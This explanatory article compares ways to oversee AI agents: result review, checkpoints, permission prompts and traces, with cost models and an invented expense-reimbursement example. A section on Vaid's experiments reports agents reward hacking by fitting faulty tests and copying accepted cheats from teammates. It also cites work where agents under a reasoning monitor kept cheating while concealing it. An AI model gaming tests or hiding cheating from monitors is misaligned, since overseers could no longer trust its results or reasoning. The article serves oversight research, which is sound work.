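# Where people should check an AI agent's work: results, checkpoints or full traces

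## What a person can check when an agent does the work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, files or a command line. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts agents with basic chatbots, which produce a single output for each query. An agent continues from step to step, mostly without direct human involvement. Coding agents change programs, browser agents fill shopping carts, and research agents read hundreds of pages and write a report. Such tasks already took from a few minutes to a few hours in 2025, according to *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Microsoft research prototype for working alongside an agent.

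When an agent does the work, a person is still responsible for it. This supervisor may correct, stop or reject the work, and has to decide whether to look at the finished result, a few points along the way, or the whole record of steps. The role is older than AI agents, and researchers in supervisory control have for decades studied people who direct and monitor automated machines instead of operating them by hand. For agents, the practical question is which way of checking catches the most serious errors with the least time and attention for each kind of task.

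### One month of expenses, four ways to check it

In an invented example, the office manager of a small firm asks an agent to reconcile the staff's expenses for March and pay everyone back. In steps 1 to 8, the agent collects claims, receipts and card statements. In steps 9 to 34, it matches them, sorts them into categories and works out what the firm owes each person. It writes a spreadsheet at step 35, sends four payments in steps 36 to 39 and writes a short summary at step 40. It makes two mistakes. At step 14, it overlooks a hotel's refund of €180, so one employee will get €640 instead of €460. At step 31, it finds two people called J. Meyer in the list of payees and picks the wrong one.

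A handoff is a moment when work or a decision passes between an agent and its supervisor. What the manager can catch depends heavily on what the agent shows her then. The simplest design has one handoff, at the end, when she receives the final artifact, or finished product, which here is the spreadsheet and its summary. The columns add up, but both mistakes are silent defects, meaning errors in work that looks complete and passes the checks provided.

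She can still find them with the right test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers a similar problem, a billing function in which a coding agent had ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the fault, and a test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. The office manager could similarly search the card statement for refunds, but she will do so only if she suspects that refunds are the problem, and the agent's summary is unlikely to give her that idea. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise result can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred.

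Another design adds two earlier handoffs. One is plan approval, in which the agent shows its proposed steps before starting work and the manager accepts, edits or rejects them. In Magentic-UI, the plan is a list of plain-language instructions, and the agent does nothing until the user accepts it. Mozannar and colleagues expect this to help because a misunderstanding is much easier to fix before a long run than after it, and because users often know things the agent does not, such as which shop officially sells a particular charger. The office manager might add "subtract refunds" to the plan. That would make the first mistake less likely, but the agent could still carry out a correct plan badly.

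She probably would not have learned about the two Meyers from the plan. She can check for such problems at a checkpoint, a chosen point during the task where the agent stops and she reviews the work so far. If it comes after step 35, she sees four names, four amounts and four account numbers before the money leaves the firm's account. In guidance for executives introducing its ChatGPT Work product, OpenAI recommends checkpoints for complex or consequential work, plus a review of the final deliverable before anyone shares it or bases a decision on it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds a control that lets the supervisor pause the agent or take over at any time, but this helps only if she is watching.

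The third option is for the agent to show a permission prompt at every step. A permission prompt is a request to approve a single action before the agent takes it, so the manager would have to answer 40 of them. Commercial products mostly let users choose to be asked less often. The settings in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* range from asking before the system reads or changes anything to allowing all supported actions. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. In the expenses case, that agent would stop for the four payments and little else.

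Approval prompts reveal some errors better than others. No prompt shows the overlooked refund, because it is an omission, and "write 640 in cell F12" looks harmless. The payment prompt does show the wrong Meyer, but it comes after at least 35 requests that gave the manager no reason to object. People approve nearly all such prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

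Finally, the manager can let the agent finish and then read the trace, the record of its steps, including actions, stated reasons, screenshots and summaries. Both mistakes are in the trace, at steps 14 and 31. If each step takes her half a minute, the reading takes 20 minutes, and she might have checked the four payments by hand in less. A trace can also be inaccurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant ordered a pizza and side dishes through a web agent. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

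### Side effects, and what nobody can undo

The pizza order shows why "outcome" needs a careful definition. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the outcome as the state of the environment when the agent stops. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. By this definition, the outcome of the expenses task includes the spreadsheet, the money in four bank accounts, and any record the agent changed or message it sent along the way. A manager who checks only the spreadsheet misses the rest of the outcome, which is arguably more important.

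She can repair some of the rest. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring what an agent changed. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent who acted must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An edit to a private spreadsheet with a saved earlier version meets all three. The payment to the wrong Meyer fails the last two, because the money is now in a stranger's account and only the stranger or a bank can send it back.

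If Meyer does return the money, the firm's balance recovers, but this is compensation rather than restoration, because the right Meyer has still had to wait and someone has spent an afternoon on the phone. Waghmare and Sufi stress that having a refund or delete function does not show that all the consequences are limited. Disclosure cannot be reversed. If the agent had emailed the staff's expense claims to an outside address, deleting the message would not erase what the reader had learned. Even a technically perfect undo can do damage, as when restoring an old copy of a file overwrites a colleague's later work.

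*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for with some loss, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. A task's reversibility ratio, ρ, is the share of its actions in the first two classes. A run of n steps is expected to contain at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that cannot be undone without loss. In the expenses task, 36 of the 40 steps read, calculate or write to a private file, so ρ is 0.9, and the remaining four are the payments. A better model or prompt does not reduce the loss from reversing them, but better tools can, and so can a workflow that leaves irreversible steps until late, which is why the checkpoint comes after step 35.

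It is less certain how common such actions are in practice. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call. Their draft ratings put 62% in the lowest class, which covers read-only calls, and 21% in the highest, which covers disclosure to outsiders. Sufi later reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The new ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67, so even the scheme's creators find it hard to judge what a person can undo.

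Checking an irreversible action afterwards, then, may limit the damage or prevent a repetition, but it cannot stop the action. This is true even if the agent reports honestly. In one condition of the experiment in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents were asked to cancel a record when a second record also matched the request, much like the two Meyers. In 63% of the runs in which the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

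### How to measure oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Harm is hard to produce in a laboratory, so researchers usually plant errors in the work and measure how well a supervisor finds them. The detection rate is the share of errors she catches. A false alarm is sound work that she stops or rejects. Each error she lets through is a case of overreliance, which means accepting the agent's work when it is wrong.

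Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a tempting shortcut and a bad one when errors are rare. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 10 of them wrong. Four imaginary supervisors might do as follows:

| Supervisor | Errors caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Detection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Checks lightly | 4 | 3 | 40% | 91% |
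| Checks closely | 9 | 14 | 90% | 85% |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 10% |

Accuracy alone is misleading because the supervisor who never looks scores 90%, higher than the one who catches nine errors out of ten. The detection rate alone is also misleading because it ranks the person who rejects everything first. The choice between the light and the close checker depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Close checking misses five fewer errors but raises eleven more false alarms, so, ignoring the time spent checking, it is better whenever a missed error is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition seems easily met when a missed error means a payment to a stranger and a false alarm means a second look at a receipt.

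Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from sound work. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. The light checker scores about 1.6 and the close checker about 2.3, so the close checker is better at telling errors from sound work, not just more inclined to report errors.

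A study can only measure how well people tell errors from sound work if it includes both. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave each participant 18 agent actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went beyond it. Blocking a required action is a false alarm, and allowing one of the other 7 is a miss.

The detection rate is an incomplete measure for comparing designs because it leaves out the errors a design prevents. If plan approval prevents five of the ten errors and the manager then catches two of the remaining five, her detection rate is still 40%, but she misses three errors instead of six. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports separately how often problematic actions occur and how often users successfully intervene. The detection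 rate also counts every error equally. If nine of the ten errors are taxi rides in the wrong category and the tenth is the payment to the wrong Meyer, a supervisor who catches only the payment has a detection rate of 10% but has probably helped the firm more than one who catches the nine taxi rides.

Checking an agent's work also takes time, attention and mental effort. Recording how long people spend measures part of this effort, provided the recording covers a long enough period. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that reduced supervision moves the work of verification to other stages, because someone has to set the agent's limits beforehand and repair unintended effects afterwards. Timing only the manager's final review would make the design with the least supervision seem to take less effort than it does.

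Researchers mostly measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls the de facto method for asking people how hard a task was. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings. A low score can mean that the check was well designed or that the supervisor hardly checked.

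A person's confidence is measured separately and is useful when compared with what they actually caught. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how well people believe they checked), behavioral oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). Their 36 participants missed a silent defect in 43 tasks. In 34 of those tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

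## Arguments for judging results and for judging the process

Managers had to choose between checking results and watching the work long before AI agents existed, and the most useful theory about this choice comes from studies of factories, shops and pay. Because the theory is about people, only part of it applies to agents.

### Outputs, behavior and any other clue

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) starts from the observation that an organization can measure only two things, what its employees do and what results from it. Which one to measure depends on whether anyone can measure the output precisely and whether managers understand how the work produces it. Ouchi gives an example workplace for each combination, and the last column of the table adds roughly equivalent agent tasks.

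| Managers understand the method | They can measure the output | Ouchi's example | What to check | Similar agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Tin can plant | Behavior | Applying a written expense policy to receipts |
| No | Yes | Women's boutique | Output | Making a slow program run faster |
| Yes | Yes | Apollo moon program | Either | Paying invoices |
| No | No | Research laboratory | Neither | Proposing a five-year strategy |

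If every worker and machine in a can plant follows the right steps, the cans will come out right even if nobody inspects them. Nobody can write rules for being a good fashion buyer, but a boutique's owner can count sales and markdowns. A research laboratory may wait fifty years to learn what a discovery was worth, so it relies on selecting and training its scientists carefully. For agents, the nearest equivalent to selecting and training is probably choosing the model and limiting what it can access, both of which happen before the task starts.

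The result of an Apollo mission was easy to judge, since the capsule either came back or it did not. Ouchi says an organization would normally pick the cheaper kind of control in this situation, but a single failure would have been so damaging that hundreds of ground controllers watched every step. A clear result doesn't help much if the supervisor cannot accept a bad one. The same is true of payments on a smaller scale.

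Watching how work is done can take many more people than judging the results. In a company that Ouchi studied, 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, mostly by comparing bids and past deliveries, without judging how the manufacturers ran their factories. In the same company's warehouse, about 150 managers looked after some 1,250 workers, largely by watching them. Judging results would be harder for an agent's supervisor than it was for the buyers, because competing bids showed them what a fair price was, and the supervisor seldom has any. Ouchi also warns that close monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy and leaves them merely compliant. That problem doesn't arise with agents, although reading every line of a trace may lower the supervisor's own morale.

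Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested a related theory on 54 specialty shops in a shopping center near San Francisco. She treated salaries as pay for behavior and commissions as pay for outcomes. She expected salaries where selling was routine, managers could easily watch their staff, commissions were costly to administer, and the trade was risky. Together, these factors correctly classified 45 of the 54 shops by pay scheme (83%), while guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 33 (61%). How routine the job was mattered most. This is evidence of how shops pay their staff, and it supports the theory as advice only if competition had already driven out the shops with bad pay schemes.

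Eisenhardt also treats information about behavior as something an employer can buy, for example through budgets, reports or extra layers of management. With AI agents, software records the steps almost for free, but reading the record is expensive. A supervisor can therefore have a complete record of an agent's behavior and still not know what it did.

Economists have a more permissive answer, which is to use both kinds of evidence and anything else that helps. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modeled a worker who chooses an action, such as how hard to work, that the employer cannot see. The employer sees only the payoff x, which depends partly on luck. Holmström proved that any additional information about the action, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. This became known as the informativeness principle. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance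 and Beyond* (2016), gives a simple test for a worker who can make either a high effort (H) or a low one (L). Let y be the extra signal, and compare how likely the two observations are under each effort:

l(x, y) = f_H(x, y) / f_L(x, y)

The employer should use y if it changes this likelihood ratio for a given x, and otherwise ignore it. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If the householder's precautions affect only the chance of a break-in, the break-in is evidence about those precautions, but the size of the loss adds none. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and pay for the rest of the damage.

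The same arithmetic can help decide which parts of an agent's work to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the columns of the expenses spreadsheet balance in 95% of careful runs and 90% of careless ones. The ratio is 1.06, so balanced columns are very weak evidence of care. If the trace contains a search for refunds in 90% of careful runs and 20% of careless ones, whether or not the columns balance, the search has a ratio of 4.5. If a closing message that all claims are in order appears equally often in both kinds of run, its ratio is 1, and the manager can skip it.

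A signal can also help distinguish bad work from bad luck. Holmström recommends comparing workers who face the same conditions. For example, if four agents all fail on the same supplier's website, the problem is more likely to be the website than the agents.

As *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) points out, the principle establishes only that a more precise signal has some benefit, and an employer still has to work out whether that benefit exceeds the cost. The principle also comes from a theory of pay. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring gains nothing if the worker is indifferent to risk, because a suitable contract alone then solves the incentive problem. No such contract is available for an AI agent, which earns no wage and bears no losses. The statistical part of the theory, however, may fit agents better than employees. The employer in Holmström's model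 already knows that the contract will produce high effort, so she has nothing left to infer, whereas a supervisor opening an agent's spreadsheet doesn't know what she will find.

The more serious limit is gaming. In his lecture, Holmström considers an employer who values only real work, e₁, but rewards a measure x = e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is manipulation. The stronger the reward for x, the more manipulation the employer gets. The bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. By the estimates Holmström cites, the accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but cost it $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation. His remedy is often to weaken the reward for whatever is easy to measure.

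### The case for supervising the process

Some AI safety researchers argue for supervising the process instead of the outcome. They would break a long task into steps that make sense on their own, so that a person can judge whether each step is the right thing to do without waiting for its result.

One reason to judge the process is that people sometimes have to act before they can check the results, as with a forecast for 2050 or the long-term effects of a law. They can still trust some untested work. Engineers open a bridge before any traffic has crossed it because they understand the parts and the calculations. Another reason is that results can be gamed. Almost every measure of success is a stand-in for what people want, and a system that keeps getting better at scoring well will eventually find unintended ways to do so if those are easier. A result can then look good for bad reasons,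 and checking more results of the same kind won't help.

Critics of judging the process reply that people have limited time for supervision and might better spend it specifying the outcome. Developers also face commercial pressure to judge only results, because a system usually scores better when they tune the whole of it for its final score and stop requiring every step to make sense. This is roughly what happened in image recognition and language processing.

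The argument also gives less support for supervising from traces than it seems to, because it concerns systems that people deliberately build from parts they understand. A typical trace contains a model's account of steps it chose itself, and experiments on checking finished work have found that a reasonable-looking process can mislead reviewers.

Developers have had a similar debate about training. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer for school mathematics. The two methods produced about equally accurate answers, but feedback on the steps produced sounder reasoning. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) then found step-by-step feedback clearly better on harder problems. Since then, however, developers have relied heavily on rewarding answers that a program can check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of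 Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a drawback of training on the reasoning itself. When Baker and colleagues (2025) made a monitor of the model's reasoning part of the training reward, agents under strong optimization kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Training a model to produce good traces may therefore make those traces worse evidence.

### People who answer for results or for methods

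Psychologists have made a similar comparison with people, telling them that they will have to answer either for how they reach a judgment or for how accurate it is. In an early study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people judge the attitudes of others. According to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, that study found that people who had to justify their judgments had a more realistic idea of how accurate they were, but people who answered for their process also used irrelevant information more often.

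Later results are mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which answering for the process improved judgments when each clue added to the answer separately, but gave no such advantage when the clues interacted. Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit in either kind of task. Participants, 144 in the first experiment and 110 in the second, estimated the toxicity of invented bugs on a scale from 0 to 50, using features such as leg length. Some had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them. In the later test, the average error of those who had given explanations was 6.2 points in both experiments, against 5.5 and 5.8 for those who had not, and the statistical analysis of the first experiment favored the conclusion that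 explaining had no effect. Explaining a judgment did make people less confident in it.

These are short laboratory tasks. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), by contrast, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues followed 1,850 forecasters for ten months as they answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. All the forecasters had the same training, and the researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for accuracy, for process, or for both. Half of each person's process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of that person's written reasons.

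The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and computed a Brier score, an error measure from 0 (perfect) to 2. A 75% forecast for something that then happens scores 0.125. The group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, the group accountable for both accuracy and process scored 0.30, and the group accountable for process alone scored 0.33. Forecasters who weren't held accountable for either scored 0.41, though they also had no training and the researchers had recruited them differently. But the process group's explanations were more useful to other people. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of each scheme, and a better way of scoring process might have produced better results.

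The result fits Ouchi's boutique, since nobody knows the correct steps for forecasting a missile test. But it bears on supervising agents only indirectly, because the forecasters were doing the work themselves. It is more relevant to how a firm should treat the supervisor. The firm could hold her responsible for errors she misses or for completing a review checklist, and these experiments give little reason to assume that the checklist is better. The firm could also do both, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2015) notes that most real systems are hybrids.

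When a supervisor looks at both the result and the process, the result biases her view of the process. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated this in five studies, published as *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Students read about other people's medical decisions or gambles and how each turned out. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had. Even so, when the outcome was good, they rated the thinking as better or the person as more competent, or were more willing to let the person decide for them. The first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same bias among 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study in which experienced pilots showed it too.

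Outside the laboratory, it is sometimes reasonable to learn from outcomes. A supervisor rarely knows everything the agent had to go on, so a bad result is fair evidence that something went wrong in the process. Outcome bias does the most damage after lucky successes. If an agent picks at random between two payees named J. Meyer and happens to pay the right one, the supervisor may conclude that its method is fine and check less next month. She could guard against this by looking at how the agent chose the payee before finding out whether the choice was right.

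### When the passing result is a cheat

Vaid's experiments challenge the case for judging agents by results. They studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass every test only by cheating. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and a total of 20,111 agents.

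Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. Once the record showed that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% of the agents who read it did the same, while 4% of those who saw only honest work cheated.

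Cheating could also spread without official approval. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each, and labeled no submission as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating partly carried over to new work. When agents got a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. In the networks, though, no agent cheated on the second problem.

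This is a weaker argument for supervising the process than it first appears, because a better check of the results also exposed the cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code without having watched the agents work, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. That figure covers only cheats, so it doesn't show how much honest work such a reviewer would reject. The tests missed the cheating because they were a poor measure of the result. Vaid accordingly recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

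A final check could not contain the damage, because a bad result can do harm in a team of agents just by being where other agents can read it. Even after the reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance only cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest agent worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been labeled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

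These percentages shouldn't be taken as rates for ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, made honest success impossible, and used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, for 14 of the 17. Models also differed greatly. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Where each argument holds

Judging an agent by its results makes sense under three conditions. First, the supervisor can measure the result she actually wants. Running time is a good measure of whether a program has become faster, but she also needs to know that it still works, and a few visible tests may not be enough to show that. Second, she can tolerate a bad result, usually because someone can reverse the agent's actions. Third, the errors that matter are visible in the result to someone who examines it properly. A faster program with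 good hidden tests and a saved earlier version meets all three conditions, so reading the agent's trace would add little.

Watching the process can compensate when a condition for judging results is missing, but only if the supervisor knows what a sound step looks like, the trace is accurate, and she has time to read it. For a strategy paper, she may have neither a measurable result nor a known method, and then a tidy record of the agent's research shouldn't reassure her much.

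In the expenses task, checking only the result would miss the overlooked refund and reveal the payment to the wrong Meyer too late. But the manager does not need to read all 40 steps either. She could check the payees before the money leaves and search the trace for the word "refund", which takes a few seconds.

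## Models of when a check is worth its cost

Searching a trace for one word takes almost no time. Most checks take longer, and theories developed for factories and shops don't cover how many a supervisor should do. Several researchers have calculated an answer. Their results range from a single check at the end to a check at nearly every step, depending mostly on how often they expect the agent to fail and how well they expect the person to notice failures.

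### What a checkpoint saves

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) look for the checkpoints that produce a correct result in the least time. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, including planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no more popular, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself".

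Most people followed the same cycle. When the agent finished, they compared the final screenshot with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they went through the record from the beginning until they found the first bad step (diagnosis). They then told the agent what to do instead (correction) and waited while it repeated everything from that step onward (redo). They reached the correction stage in 33 of the 40 trials.

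The model turns this cycle into a calculation. A task has N steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Once it makes a mistake, everything after it is wrong too until someone repairs it, so a run of three steps comes out right with probability p³. Suppose the supervisor has verified the work up to step i and will next check at step j. Let c be the time she needs to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and r the time the agent needs to redo one step. The expected time from step i to the end of the task is then

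T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + T\*(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and T\*(j) is the expected time from step j onward if all later checkpoints are in the best places. In words, she always spends c on the check. If the work is right, she carries on from j. If the first error is at step m, she inspects m − i steps to find it, the agent redoes the steps from m to the checkpoint, and the calculation resumes from the last good step. Zhou and colleagues let p and the times vary from step to step. They leave out the time she spends explaining a correction, because she has to explain each one wherever the checkpoints are.

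The formula's value at each step depends on its values at later steps, so a program solves it backward. No time remains after the final check, so T\*(N) is 0. From step N − 1, the only possible next checkpoint is the end. From step N − 2, there are two, and the program computes the time for each and keeps the quicker one. It continues like this to the start of the task, storing the best next checkpoint for every position.

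### A two-step task by hand

A task of two steps is small enough to work out on paper. Let c, d and r all equal 1, and let p be 0.85. If the supervisor has already verified step 1, only step 2 is left, and its expected time is

T₁ = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T₁)

Each check takes the person one unit of time. With probability 0.15 it reveals an error, and she then spends one unit inspecting the step and one redoing it before she checks again. The expected time for one step therefore satisfies T₁ = 1 + 0.15(2 + T₁), which gives T₁ ≈ 1.53. If she checks after each of the two steps, the whole task takes 3.06 units on average.

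If she checks only at the end, there are two ways to find an error. With probability 0.15, step 1 was wrong. She inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and she is back at the start. With probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong. She then inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and T₁ remains. The expected time E is

E = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53)

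which gives 2.39. The single check at the end is quicker by about a fifth. Other success rates give different results:

| Success per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| 0.618 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 0.85 | 2.39 | 3.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.08 | 2.06 |

The two designs tie where p² + p = 1, at about 0.62. Repeating the algebra with general costs shows why. The middle check saves time when

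p × c < (1 − p) × (r + p × d)

The left side is the cost wasted on the middle check when step 1 was right, which happens with probability p. The right side is what the check saves. If step 1 was wrong, the agent avoids redoing step 2, and if only step 2 was wrong, the supervisor avoids one inspection. A high redo cost can therefore justify a checkpoint even when the agent is fairly reliable. At p = 0.85, with c and d still at 1, the middle check is worthwhile once the cost of redoing a step exceeds about 4.8.

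Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in longer tasks. For a 16-step image-editing task, the solver put a checkpoint after nearly every step when p was 0.70 or lower. The number of checkpoints fell quickly as p rose above 0.80, and at 0.99 only the final check was left. When four steps in the middle were much less reliable than the rest, the solver placed the checkpoints mostly around them. This suggests that a supervisor who knows where her agent tends to fail should put her checks there rather than space them evenly.

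*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) deals with a related case in which a program checks the work and sends the agent back to the last checkpoint whenever it finds a fault. If one check takes as long as v steps, and the agent gets a fraction ε of its steps wrong, the best interval between checks is close to √(v/ε) steps. If a check takes as long as four steps and the agent makes one error per 100 steps, the interval is about 20 steps, so the 40-step expenses task needs one check halfway through and one at the end. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs half as many checks. If the agent makes no errors, one final check is enough.

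These calculations count only time, so they treat the four payments in the expenses task like any other steps. A two-second step that sends €640 to a stranger counts the same as any other two-second step. Zhou and colleagues recognize this and propose studying compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The model would also need a much larger penalty for "redo" when the agent cannot undo what it did.

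### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and mistakes in advance, so neither design could benefit from luck. At the assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, an agent would finish a whole task correctly only about a third of the time.

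With checkpoints, people finished in 229 seconds on average instead of 265, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17% in shopping, 7% in image editing and 16% in Overcooked. It also depended strongly on when the agent went wrong. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that checkpoints had disrupted their work.

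This is decent evidence that checkpoints can save time, but the result is narrower than the headline number suggests because all six runs in each person's comparison contained an error. A seventh run had no error and was included only so that people would not always expect one. A checkpoint can only add time when the work has no errors, so the average saving over a normal week would be smaller.

The time saved was also mostly waiting time. Across both designs, people spent an average of 32 seconds confirming, 22 seconds diagnosing and 196 seconds waiting for the agent to work. Checkpoints increased the time spent confirming and cut diagnosis by 17%, or about 4 seconds, so nearly all of the 36 seconds saved must have come from the agent repeating less work. A supervisor who does other work while the agent runs might gain little, and checkpoints would interrupt her more often.

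Nobody in the main test checked every step. The researchers simulated this instead, by making each step a checkpoint at random with some probability and running each version 5,000 times. Very few checks and very many checks both took longer, and the model's own schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. This result helps verify the solver, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the model, so it cannot show whether those assumptions describe people.

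One of them, that errors do their damage by spreading forward from an early step, has some independent support. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Checking early could therefore have saved the most work. But the study covered only failed runs, and an AI model annotated them, so the results are weak evidence of how often a typical run goes wrong early.

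In the same study, restoring the agent to its state just before the fault and redoing the work would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A person in Zhou's cycle also tells the agent what to change, but she may correct one visible step and leave in place the misunderstanding that produced it.

### When the person misses things

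The largest gap in the checkpoint model is its assumption that a check always reveals an error. In the study of eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. In two hotel bookings, it was unclear whether the agent's choice counted as wrong. In three games of Overcooked, participants saw that something had gone wrong but could not find where, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

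Besides saving time, a second check may catch an error that the first one missed. Wang and colleagues calculate the probability that an error gets past both checks by multiplying the probability that the first misses it by the probability that the second misses it given that the first did. Suppose each check misses 30% of errors. If the misses are independent, only 9% of errors get past both. If the supervisor reads the same kind of summary both times and misses 80% of what she missed before, 24% get through. She probably won't find the hotel refund by checking the spreadsheet twice, but she might find it by checking the spreadsheet once and then the card statement.

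More checks can also make each one worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. A program called a guard gives each proposed action of a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions below some threshold and escalates the others, meaning that it asks a person to approve them. The person's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

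where C is the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. With C = 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After 45 reviews she catches 60%, and from the 65th onward she catches 20%. A dangerous action can therefore get through in two ways, either because the guard never shows it to her or because she is too tired to notice it.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, and varied the threshold.

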